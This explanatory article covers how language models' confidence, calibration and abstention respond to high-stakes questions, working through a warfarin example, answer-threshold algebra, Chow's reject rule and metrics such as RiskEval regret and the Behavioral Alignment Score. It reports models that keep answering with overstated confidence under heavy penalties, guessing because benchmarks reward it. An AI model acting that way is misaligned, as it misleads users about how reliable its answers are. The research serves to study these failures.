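# How language models' confidence and abstention respond to high-risk questions, and how to measure the change

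## What do confidence, calibration and abstention mean, and when is a question high-risk?

Large language models write answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. Readers' two main protections are confidence, an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, and abstention, which means giving no answer when that estimate is too low. Research on how both change with the consequences of an error relies heavily on medical questions, because exam boards have written thousands with checkable answers and because a medical mistake can injure someone.

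Suppose a user asks a model which of four drugs is least likely to strengthen the effect of the blood thinner warfarin: trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, metronidazole, ciprofloxacin or nitrofurantoin. In one version, the question comes from a pharmacology quiz. In the other, the user's father takes warfarin, has an infection, and tonight will take whichever drug the model names. The pharmacology is the same in both versions, so nitrofurantoin is equally likely to be the right answer. But a mistake could do much more harm in the second, which affects whether the model should answer at all or send the user to a pharmacist. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair to illustrate the desired behaviour, in which the model picks an option when a mistake would matter little and defers when it could do harm. Checking whether a model behaves this way requires measuring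 separately how sure it is and whether it answers.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1, taken as the model's probability that a given answer is correct. Researchers have to construct this number because no single part of a model stores it. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts their methods into three families by whether they use token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or the confidence the model states.

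Token probabilities are a by-product of generation. At each step the model gives every token $y$ in its vocabulary a score $L(y)$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{L(y)}}{\sum_z e^{L(z)}}$$

where $x$ is the text so far. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, and the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured 14 chat models in this way. A longer answer has a probability for each token. Researchers multiply them and usually take the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens, so that long answers do not look doubtful merely for being long. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a length-corrected score of 0.71. Strictly, both numbers describe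 a wording and not a claim. If a model could equally well write "nitrofurantoin" or "the fourth drug", the two phrasings share the probability between them.

Repeated sampling avoids some of that trouble. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers agree in meaning. If seven of ten samples name nitrofurantoin, two ciprofloxacin and one metronidazole, confidence in nitrofurantoin is 0.7. A related measure is the entropy of the answers, $H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$, which is 0 when all samples agree and about 0.80 (in natural logarithms) for the seven-two-one split. Drawing ten samples takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and a model with a firm misconception will repeat it in every sample, so the wrong answer will get high confidence.

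The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Verbal confidence is the number or phrase the model gives in reply, and researchers can use it even when the model's token probabilities are unavailable. However, it can carry almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes assistant models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, right or wrong, when a prompt simply asks for a percentage. Yet *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant may distort its token probabilities, so its stated confidence can be more accurate than those probabilities.

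Neither source is better in general, partly because the scores depend on how they are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets, held each answer and its verbal confidence fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer. On average, token scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well than verbal confidence did after the bare question, but better in the original prompt. The better source clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The names of measures can also mislead. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "token probability" refers to the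 digits of the confidence figure that the model is about to write, not to the answer. Its "self-consistency" score averages the verbal confidence of the samples that agree with the majority, while most readers would expect the size of the majority.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one wrong answer at confidence 0.9 does not show that the model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model should get a tenth of such answers wrong.

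The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. If a bin's confidence averages 0.85 and 65% of its answers are correct, its gap is 0.20. The result depends somewhat on how the researcher chooses the bins.

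The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and one given with 0.6 confidence adds 0.36. A lower score is better, and a model minimises its expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

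Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Its standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

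None of these numbers is enough on its own. For example, three models could each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, but report their confidence differently.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 on 60 answers (54 right), 0.40 on 40 answers (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 on every right answer, 0.80 on every wrong one | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1 |

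The model that always reports 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which answers to check. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together for this reason. It also measures confidence before and after the model reasons (prior and posterior confidence). The last row of the table, which extends an example from Plaut and colleagues, shows a model that is badly overconfident on its wrong answers, yet anyone who knew to set a threshold of 0.85 would catch every error. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, so it is nearly the same for the constant model and the perfect ranker in the last row.

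For abstention, AUROC seems more useful than Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) allow in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They consider it less useful than calibration for deployment because it ignores what the confidence scores themselves mean, but someone who has a few questions with known answers can find a good cutoff by trial and needs only the ranking. Plaut and colleagues did this with 20 labelled questions and improved their models' scores under a rule that deducted one or two points for each error. Calibration becomes essential when the cutoff has to be set directly from how serious a mistake would be, without labelled questions. Developers publish little that would help with either task. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results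 in any.

### Abstention, coverage and the price of silence

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. The survey allows for degrees of abstention, since a model may say that it cannot answer and then offer a guess. A model that sometimes abstains can be described by its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its error rate among answered questions, which is the share of its answers that are wrong. Much of the technical literature calls this error rate "risk", a usage unrelated to danger.

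An accuracy-rejection curve shows how the accuracy of a model's remaining answers changes as it withholds more of them, starting with those it is least confident in. For the model in the table whose confidence is either 0.90 or 0.40, accuracy is 70% at full coverage, 77.5% on average when it withholds 20 of its 40 low-confidence answers, and 90% when it withholds all 40. The curve is flat for the model whose confidence is always 0.70, because the answers it withholds are no worse than the ones it keeps. For the perfect ranker, the curve reaches 100% when coverage falls to 0.7. How many answers a model should withhold depends on how serious an error would be.

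Every point on the curve involves withholding some correct answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at equal coverage and splits their remaining error into two parts: whether the method makes the answers better or worse, and what share of the withheld answers would have been wrong. That share can be modest. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), one self-questioning method withheld about 100 answers per model, and only 31.3% of them coincided with an error by the same model under ordinary step-by-step prompting, so the method withheld more than two correct answers for every error it avoided. This is still much better than chance, since ordinary prompting produced errors on about 13% of questions and random withholding would have caught errors at about that rate.

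Published scores can combine these quantities in surprising ways. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. A model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 models tested. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including abstentions, rather than among answered questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right for a net score of 46, which implies that it got 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate is then about 69%, while its error rate among answered questions is below 25%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but had a higher net score, 54, because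 it gave far fewer wrong answers. Its hallucination rate was 11%, which, together with its net score, implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

Researchers have to choose what counts as an abstention. Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), "I don't know" counts, and so does a reply that points out a flaw in the question, but a reply that answers the question as written without adequate caveats does not. In multiple-choice tests, the wording of the abstain option can greatly affect how often a model chooses it. *CLEAR* (2026) removed the correct option from a set of clinical cases and added an abstain option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 abstained in more than half of the cases when that option rejected the listed answers, but in only a quarter when it was an admission of not knowing. Because the right answer was missing, rejecting the listed answers was correct, and a model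 can choose that option without being uncertain.

### Reasons for not answering

Wen and colleagues distinguish several grounds for abstention. A model may decline because it is unsure of the answer, because a reply could harm someone, or because the question has no answer. For example, a model may refuse to give instructions for making a poison even though it could supply them accurately. Such a refusal doesn't indicate how confident the model is, so a study that counts it as a sign of uncertainty measures confidence incorrectly.

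Low confidence mostly fails to flag questions that have no answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Token-probability measures of confidence detected the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, although for most of the models they separated right from wrong answers fairly well. A detector trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.97 to 0.99. Some of that success came from the phrasing of the questions, because a detector given only their wording reached 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption, the internal detector fell to around 0.7 and token-probability confidence fell to near chance. Refusal on grounds of harm also appears to be separate. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found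 that the internal signal for an impossible mathematics or coding problem has almost no overlap with the signal that drives refusals of harmful requests.

### Three meanings of "high-risk"

Studies differ in what they mean by a high-risk question, and in some the subject is dangerous. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 30 questions that 13 mental health clinicians had rated from 1 to 5 for the harm a direct answer might do. Of 30,000 responses from five chatbots, 69.8% were direct. In the consumer apps, the share was 48.4% for high-risk questions and 4.6% for very-high-risk ones. The study recorded whether a reply was direct but not whether it was correct, so the drop may reflect only caution about harm rather than doubt about the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise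 scores medical replies by how much risky language they contain, not by whether they are correct, and gives an explicit change of dose more weight than a general mention of medication.

Elsewhere, "high-risk" refers to a penalty stated in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tell the model how many points it gains for a right answer and loses for a wrong one, with 0 for refusing. They call a setting high-risk if random guessing among four options would lose points on average. With 1 point for a right answer and minus 8 for a wrong one, a guess is worth $\frac{1}{4}(1) + \frac{3}{4}(-8) = -5.75$ points. With 8 and minus 1, it is worth 1.25. The same question can therefore be high-risk in one run and low-risk in the next. Answering can still be worthwhile in a high-risk setting, because a model that is right 95% of the time gains 0.55 points per answer on average under the harsher rule.

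A third group of studies calls a question or answer "high-risk" when an error is likely. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question and labelled the question "Risky" if at least four of the answers were wrong, whatever the subject. *HaluNet* (2025) applies "high-risk" to answers that its detector flags as likely to be false.

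Stakes are the consequences of a wrong answer, so a dangerous subject and a stated penalty both concern stakes, but a high chance of error does not. A model may be very likely to get an obscure question about a medieval bishop's birthday wrong without hurting anybody, while a question about the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller may be easy for the model and dangerous to get wrong. Lower confidence on the bishop's birthday is good calibration rather than a response to risk. Medical question sets make the two easy to confuse, because their questions can be both more dangerous and more difficult than the general-knowledge questions that researchers compare them with. The warfarin question avoids this confusion because the quiz and the father's prescription pose the same pharmacological problem and differ only in the consequences of a wrong answer.

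## What should change when a wrong answer costs more?

In the warfarin example, the quiz player and the father need the same fact, but the model should be more confident of it before naming a drug for the father to take. How much more confident depends on the value of a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. A line of algebra then gives the lowest probability of being right at which answering is worthwhile.

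### The answer threshold

In the notation of Wu and colleagues, a correct answer earns $s_{cor}$, an incorrect one $s_{inc}$ and a refusal $s_{ref}$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it is worth $p\,s_{cor} + (1-p)\,s_{inc}$ on average, while refusing is worth $s_{ref}$ for certain. Provided that a right answer is worth more than a wrong one, answering is at least as good as refusing when

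$$p \ge \frac{s_{ref} - s_{inc}}{s_{cor} - s_{inc}}$$

The top of the fraction is the loss that a model avoids by refusing instead of being wrong, and the bottom is the whole gap between wrong and right. Doubling all three payoffs, or adding a point to each, changes nothing. Researchers can therefore use a simpler scale on which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, the penalty. The fraction then becomes the answer threshold:

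$$\tau = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 10 gives 0.909 and a penalty of 100 gives 0.990. Equivalently, the odds of being right, $p/(1-p)$, must be at least $\lambda$ to 1, a form convenient for regression. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 cuts the acceptable chance of error from 9.1% to 1%. If a model's stated confidence is always a multiple of 5%, 95% is too low for the larger penalty, and only 100%, which implies certainty, meets the threshold.

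The confidence threshold for answering differs widely between two of the scoring rules that Wu and colleagues use. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the threshold is 8/9, or 0.889. If a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, it is 1/5, or 0.2. Their questions have four options, so the most likely option always has a probability of at least 0.25, and a model should never refuse under the second rule. When a right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold is 0.25, the boundary of their high-risk settings. Wu and colleagues also give an example of faulty reasoning under the first rule. The model put its confidence at 0.95, noted that a loss of 8 outweighs a gain of 1, and concluded that it should not answer. It should have answered, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.889, but it compared the payoffs without weighting them by their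 probabilities.

Refusing can also do harm. If the father's infection is serious, waiting until the pharmacy opens may harm him. Suppose the score for refusing, $s_{ref}$, is therefore −1 instead of 0. The threshold under the harsher rule falls from 0.889 to $(-1+8)/(1+8)$, or 0.778. The model should now give an answer that has a 0.8 probability of being correct, which it should have withheld when refusing scored 0. Giving that answer scores −0.8 on average, which is better than the −1 for refusing.

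The value of refusing also depends on who answers instead. If a pharmacist takes over at once and is right 97% of the time, refusing is worth $0.97 - 0.03 \times 8 = 0.73$ points. The threshold then rises to 0.97, so the model should answer only if it is at least as reliable as the pharmacist. Subtracting the one point for delay lowers the threshold to about 0.86. A benchmark that gives 0 for every abstention ignores both the pharmacist's accuracy and the delay, so the abstention rate that maximises its score may be wrong for a clinic.

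### Chow's reject rule

The rule is much older than language models. For machines that read worn or badly printed characters, Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned a weight in advance to the consequences of each decision and sought the system with the lowest expected risk. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting a character and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

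This problem is now called classification with rejection, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule in current notation. An error costs 1, a rejection costs $c$ and a correct label costs nothing, so the system should pick a label only if its probability exceeds $1 - c$. Putting payoffs of 0, −1 and $-c$ into the general formula gives the same result. A rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of 4, because both set the threshold at 0.8. For a single known cost, the system doesn't need an exact probability. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A model that faces many different penalties needs to distinguish them, because a penalty of 10 puts the threshold between those two numbers.

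Chow's result assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. Suppose a language model reports 0.95 confidence on a group of answers, of which only 70% are right. With a penalty of 8, the reported confidence clears the threshold, and each answer loses 1.7 points on average. Someone who knew about the error could correct the model's figures or set a stricter threshold. By analogy with the 2000 proposal, the threshold might have to differ between drug interactions and film trivia if the model is overconfident about only one of them.

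### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Refusing and answering incorrectly therefore score the same, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it names a random date and no chance if it abstains.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes. Every possible answer key awards the point to some response, so at least one response must have a positive chance of earning it. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods and between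 models. When abstentions get no credit, a method that replaces wrong answers with honest abstentions doesn't improve the score, and it lowers the score if it also withholds a few right answers.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking of models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it averages −0.56 points per question against −0.05 for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, which indicates that its lower accuracy in the first comparison came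 from declining to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question. The 2025 version tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target $t$, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The target is the answer threshold, and $t/(1-t)$ is the threshold formula solved for the penalty. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, which would put the threshold at 0.667; the 2026 version has 3.) A target of 0 means no penalty, as in an ordinary exam, so the model should make its best guess. If the prompt omits the target, a model that abstains more does better under harsh scoring, and one that guesses more does better under lenient scoring. Stating the target allows one model to be the best under both.

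The 2026 version mostly uses an equivalent reward rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from each value and dividing by $1-t$ recovers the penalty version, so for $t = 0.75$ the values 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. The best decisions are the same under both rules, but the scores are on different scales. At a target of 0.9, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the same difference between two methods as 0.006 on the reward scale and 0.063 on the penalty scale. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which scale each one uses.

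Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on four leading models of late 2025, using a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers stated in the prompt, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same reversal. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Without the safeguard, however, each still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than never answering.

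The proposal tests only part of what a model needs to handle the warfarin question. A model told that a mistake loses 9 points needs to apply a threshold, but the father will not mention points, so the model has to work out for itself that a mistake could be serious. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that tests with a hidden but realistic penalty could measure whether a model recognises how severe an error would be. Such tests are harder to build because people disagree about how large the penalty for a given harm should be. Stating the penalty avoids that dispute, which seems a good reason to start there, but passing would not show that a model can tell a dangerous question from a harmless one.

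### Why the stakes should leave the probability alone

Only the threshold depends on the penalty, so higher stakes should raise the threshold and leave the probability $p$ unchanged, as in the two versions of the warfarin question.

A model counts the danger twice if it lowers its confidence because a question is dangerous and then compares that lower confidence with a higher threshold. Suppose its answer has a 0.93 probability of being correct, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer loses 8. The expected score for answering is $0.93 - 0.07 \times 8 = 0.37$ points. If the model lowers its confidence to 0.85, which is below the threshold of 0.889, it abstains and loses that expected gain. The lower figure is also miscalibrated, and it would mislead another user for whom a wrong answer is less harmful.

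This reasoning assumes that the stakes carry no information about the answer. In ordinary use they might. For example, people who mention a hospital may tend to ask about unusual cases, and a model would then be right to be less confident. An experimenter can remove this connection by assigning penalties to questions at random.

Under that assumption, Moon derives two consequences that researchers can check without a confidence figure. As the stated threshold rises, coverage cannot rise, and a model that declines a question at one threshold cannot answer it at a higher one. Across 12 versions of small open models, the models violated the second condition on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on about 40%. Moon adds that random variation could have produced some of these reversals, and that the stated threshold might have changed the models' beliefs. Passing both checks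 wouldn't prove that a model follows the threshold, because a model that always abstains also passes them.

A more practical objection is that high stakes justify more thinking, and thinking can change a probability. The same arithmetic supports the first claim. Suppose an answer has a 0.8 probability of being correct, and a check would reveal for certain whether it is. With a penalty of 8 and no check, the model should abstain and score 0. With the check, it can answer only when the answer is correct, and averages 0.8 points. With a penalty of 0.25, it should answer even without the check and would average 0.75, so the check adds only 0.05. The check adds sixteen times as much at the higher penalty, so the model should check more when the stakes are high.

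High stakes can make an answer worth checking, but the model's confidence then changes because of what the check reveals. Suppose the model is 0.8 confident in its answer and the check will settle whether it is right. Its confidence has an 80% chance of rising to 1 and a 20% chance of falling to 0, which averages out at 0.8. If the model can replace a bad answer with a better one, its average confidence in the final answer can only stay level or rise. Extra thinking should therefore not make a calibrated model generally less confident whenever a prompt mentions danger. It might do so in an overconfident model, if it uncovers problems that the model had overlooked. An experiment on stakes has to record how long the model reasons, or hold that length fixed.

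Another objection is that verbal confidence can work as advice rather than as a report of the model's probability. When an adviser tells a patient "I'm 80% sure", the patient may act on it, and a careful adviser might choose a lower figure if the patient tends to hear 80% as a yes. If models do the same, their verbal confidence may fall as the stakes rise even though the underlying probability hasn't changed. A drop in verbal confidence would then be poor evidence of a drop in belief. This is a weaker argument for shading the number, because a model can give its honest figure and add that the father should not take anything before calling a pharmacist. Some users will ignore such a warning, and Kalai and colleagues (2026) suggest that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from them. That would change what the model answers without changing its probability.

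The deepest disagreement is over whether the stakes affect what a person knows, as well as what they should do. The philosopher Jason Stanley has argued that they do, as have Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath in joint work. In a well-known example, someone remembers that their bank opens on Saturdays. On their view, if little depends on it, the person knows that the bank will be open this Saturday. If missing a payment would ruin them, the same memory isn't enough for knowledge, and they ought to go in and check.

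The view need not apply to degrees of belief, though. In the bank example, the person's memory is equally reliable in both versions, and only the standard for "knowing" changes, much as the answer threshold does. Someone could hold that the person is 93% sure in both cases but knows in only one. Stakes affect the probability itself only if we add a further premise, for instance that a person's evidence consists of what they know, so that losing knowledge means losing evidence. The threshold model is incompatible with the view and this premise together, and a reader who accepts both will think it separates stakes from probability too sharply. A language model that answers "I know it's nitrofurantoin" to the quiz player and "I think it's nitrofurantoin" to the father may be using the words correctly, so researchers studying whether confidence depends on stakes should ask for a number.

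### Measuring the response to stakes

The simplest measure is the abstention rate as a function of the penalty. For a model that follows the rule, the rate at penalty $\lambda$ is the share of questions on which its confidence is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so it can only rise or stay level as the penalty grows. A model can follow the rule and still have a flat curve. If its confidence is above 0.995 on half of the questions and below 0.3 on the other half, it should abstain on 50% of them at penalties of both 1 and 100. Researchers therefore need the model's confidence on each question to judge its curve.

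Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, define two measures that use the threshold $\tau$. Their framework, RiskEval, states penalties of up to 100 in the prompt and records the model's decision to answer or abstain, along with its verbal confidence $c$. They found that the decisions barely changed with the penalty. One of the measures, policy consistency, is the share of questions on which the model does what its confidence implies, answering when $c$ is at least $\tau$ and abstaining otherwise.

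Regret measures how much a wrong decision costs. By the model's own confidence, answering is worth $c - (1-c)\lambda$ points, which equals $(1+\lambda)(c - \tau)$, and abstaining is worth 0. A model that makes the wrong choice therefore gives up $(1+\lambda)\,|c - \tau|$ points in expectation. This grows with the penalty even if the model's behaviour stays the same, so Wang and colleagues divide by $1+\lambda$. The normalized regret of a question is

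$$\overline{R} = \begin{cases} |c - \tau| & \text{if the decision goes against the threshold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model's confidence on five questions is 0.995, 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. Whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, it answers the first four and abstains on the last.

| Penalty | Threshold | Abstention rate implied by confidence | Actual abstention rate | Policy consistency | Mean normalized regret |
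|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 60% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 80% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.114 |

At a penalty of 10, the model should have abstained on the questions where its confidence was 0.85 and 0.60. These fall below the threshold by 0.059 and 0.309, which averages to 0.074 over all five questions. Without normalization, the expected loss per question is 0.81 points at a penalty of 10 and 11.5 points at a penalty of 100.

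Abstaining at the right rate does not guarantee good decisions. At a penalty of 10, a different model with the same confidence figures could abstain on the questions at 0.995, 0.95 and 0.30. Its abstention rate would be the 60% that its confidence implies, but it would have withheld the two answers it was most confident in and answered two questions on which it should have abstained. Its policy consistency would be 0.2, and its mean normalized regret would be 0.099.

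Policy consistency and regret are both calculated as if the model's stated confidence were accurate, so an overconfident model can score well on them while losing points. Suppose a model states 0.95 confidence on every question, is right on 60%, and answers everything at a penalty of 10. Its consistency is a perfect 1 and its regret is 0, yet it loses an average of 3.4 points per question, when it would have lost none by abstaining.

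Something similar happened in RiskEval's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Averaged over penalties of 10 and above, Qwen3-Next-Think had the lowest regret of ten models, 0.025, but a penalty-normalized score of −0.790. Its confidence averaged 0.935, and the thresholds for those penalties run from 0.909 to 0.990. With confidence so close to the thresholds, few of its decisions could add much regret, whether it answered or abstained. GPT-5-nano had the highest regret, 0.368, but lost fewer points, with a score of −0.688. Its confidence averaged 0.506 and had the best Brier score of the ten, so by these more accurate estimates it clearly should have abstained on most of the questions it answered. Its high regret came from answering despite low confidence, which is a different fault from having inaccurate confidence. Both measures should be reported alongside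 the points a model actually won or lost.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), from Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) in *BAS*, penalizes overconfidence directly. It is calculated for hypothetical users, each with a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, who accept the model's answer if its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$ and ignore it otherwise. An ignored answer earns 0 points, a correct accepted answer earns 1, and a wrong accepted answer loses $t/(1-t)$, the same penalty as before. BAS is the average score over all thresholds, weighted equally.

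Only people with thresholds up to $s$ accept the answer, so the average is an integral from 0 to $s$. For a right answer it comes to $s$. For a wrong one it is

$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −5.91 at 0.999. Between confidences of 0.9 and 0.999, the Brier score changes little, from 0.81 to 0.998, and AUROC may not change at all.

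Truthful confidence gives the highest expected BAS, and the reason is visible without algebra. A person with threshold $t$ gains from accepting the answer if the true probability $p$ is above $t$ and loses if it is below. Reporting $s = p$ leads every one of these people to the right decision. A higher figure persuades those with thresholds between $p$ and $s$ to accept an answer that is too risky for them, and a lower one puts off people who would have gained. The calculus agrees. The expected score is

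$$p\,s + (1-p)\bigl(s + \ln(1-s)\bigr) = s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$$

and its slope, $1 - (1-p)/(1-s)$, is zero only at $s = p$, positive below that point and negative above it.

Overstating confidence lowers the expected score more than understating it by the same amount. If an answer has a 0.8 probability of being correct, reporting 0.8 scores 0.478 on average, reporting 0.95 scores 0.351 and reporting 0.65 scores 0.440. Overstating by 0.15 therefore loses more than three times as much as understating by 0.15. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 1, and at exactly 1 the score would be minus infinity, so Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues require confidence to be below 1. A few wrong answers given with near-certainty can still dominate the average. On competition mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and had a BAS of −5.06, about what a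 model with that accuracy would get by claiming 99.9% confidence on every problem.

Weighting every threshold equally favours low stakes. Half of the thresholds are below 0.5, where the penalty for an error is smaller than the reward for a right answer. Only a tenth correspond to penalties more than 9 times the reward, and a hundredth to penalties more than 99 times the reward. A hospital would want to weight the thresholds differently, and Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues allow for this with a weighting function. Reporting true confidence is still the best strategy under any such weighting, because it leads to the right decision at each threshold.

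The score also doesn't measure the model's own decision to answer or abstain, because the scoring procedure, not the model, applies every threshold. A model that never abstains, however large the penalty in the prompt, can have an excellent BAS if its stated confidence is accurate. That model would do badly on policy consistency, whereas BAS would detect a model that claims 0.95 confidence on everything.

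## Do models abstain more when they are told the penalty for an error?

A model that follows the answer threshold should answer fewer questions as the announced penalty grows, unless it is confident enough in all its answers to stay above the threshold. In most experiments since 2025, models respond much less than this. Small changes in wording often affect abstention more than the size of the penalty does, although four leading models of late 2025 did abstain more when the prompt stated a higher threshold. A model may score poorly under a heavy penalty because it ignores the penalty or because it is too sure of its wrong answers, and the experiments differ in how well they separate these two causes.

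### Announced payoffs on multiple-choice exams

Wu and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions: MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 subjects from the humanities to the sciences) and GPQA (graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology). The prompt stated the payoffs and instructed the model to score as high as possible. In the two high-risk settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4, so the threshold for answering was 0.889 or 0.8. In the two low-risk settings, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, so the threshold was 0.2 or 0.111. A control prompt did not mention payoffs or refusal.

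Telling models that an error would lose 8 points raised their average score on GPQA only slightly, from −3.66 to −3.47 points per question. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0.

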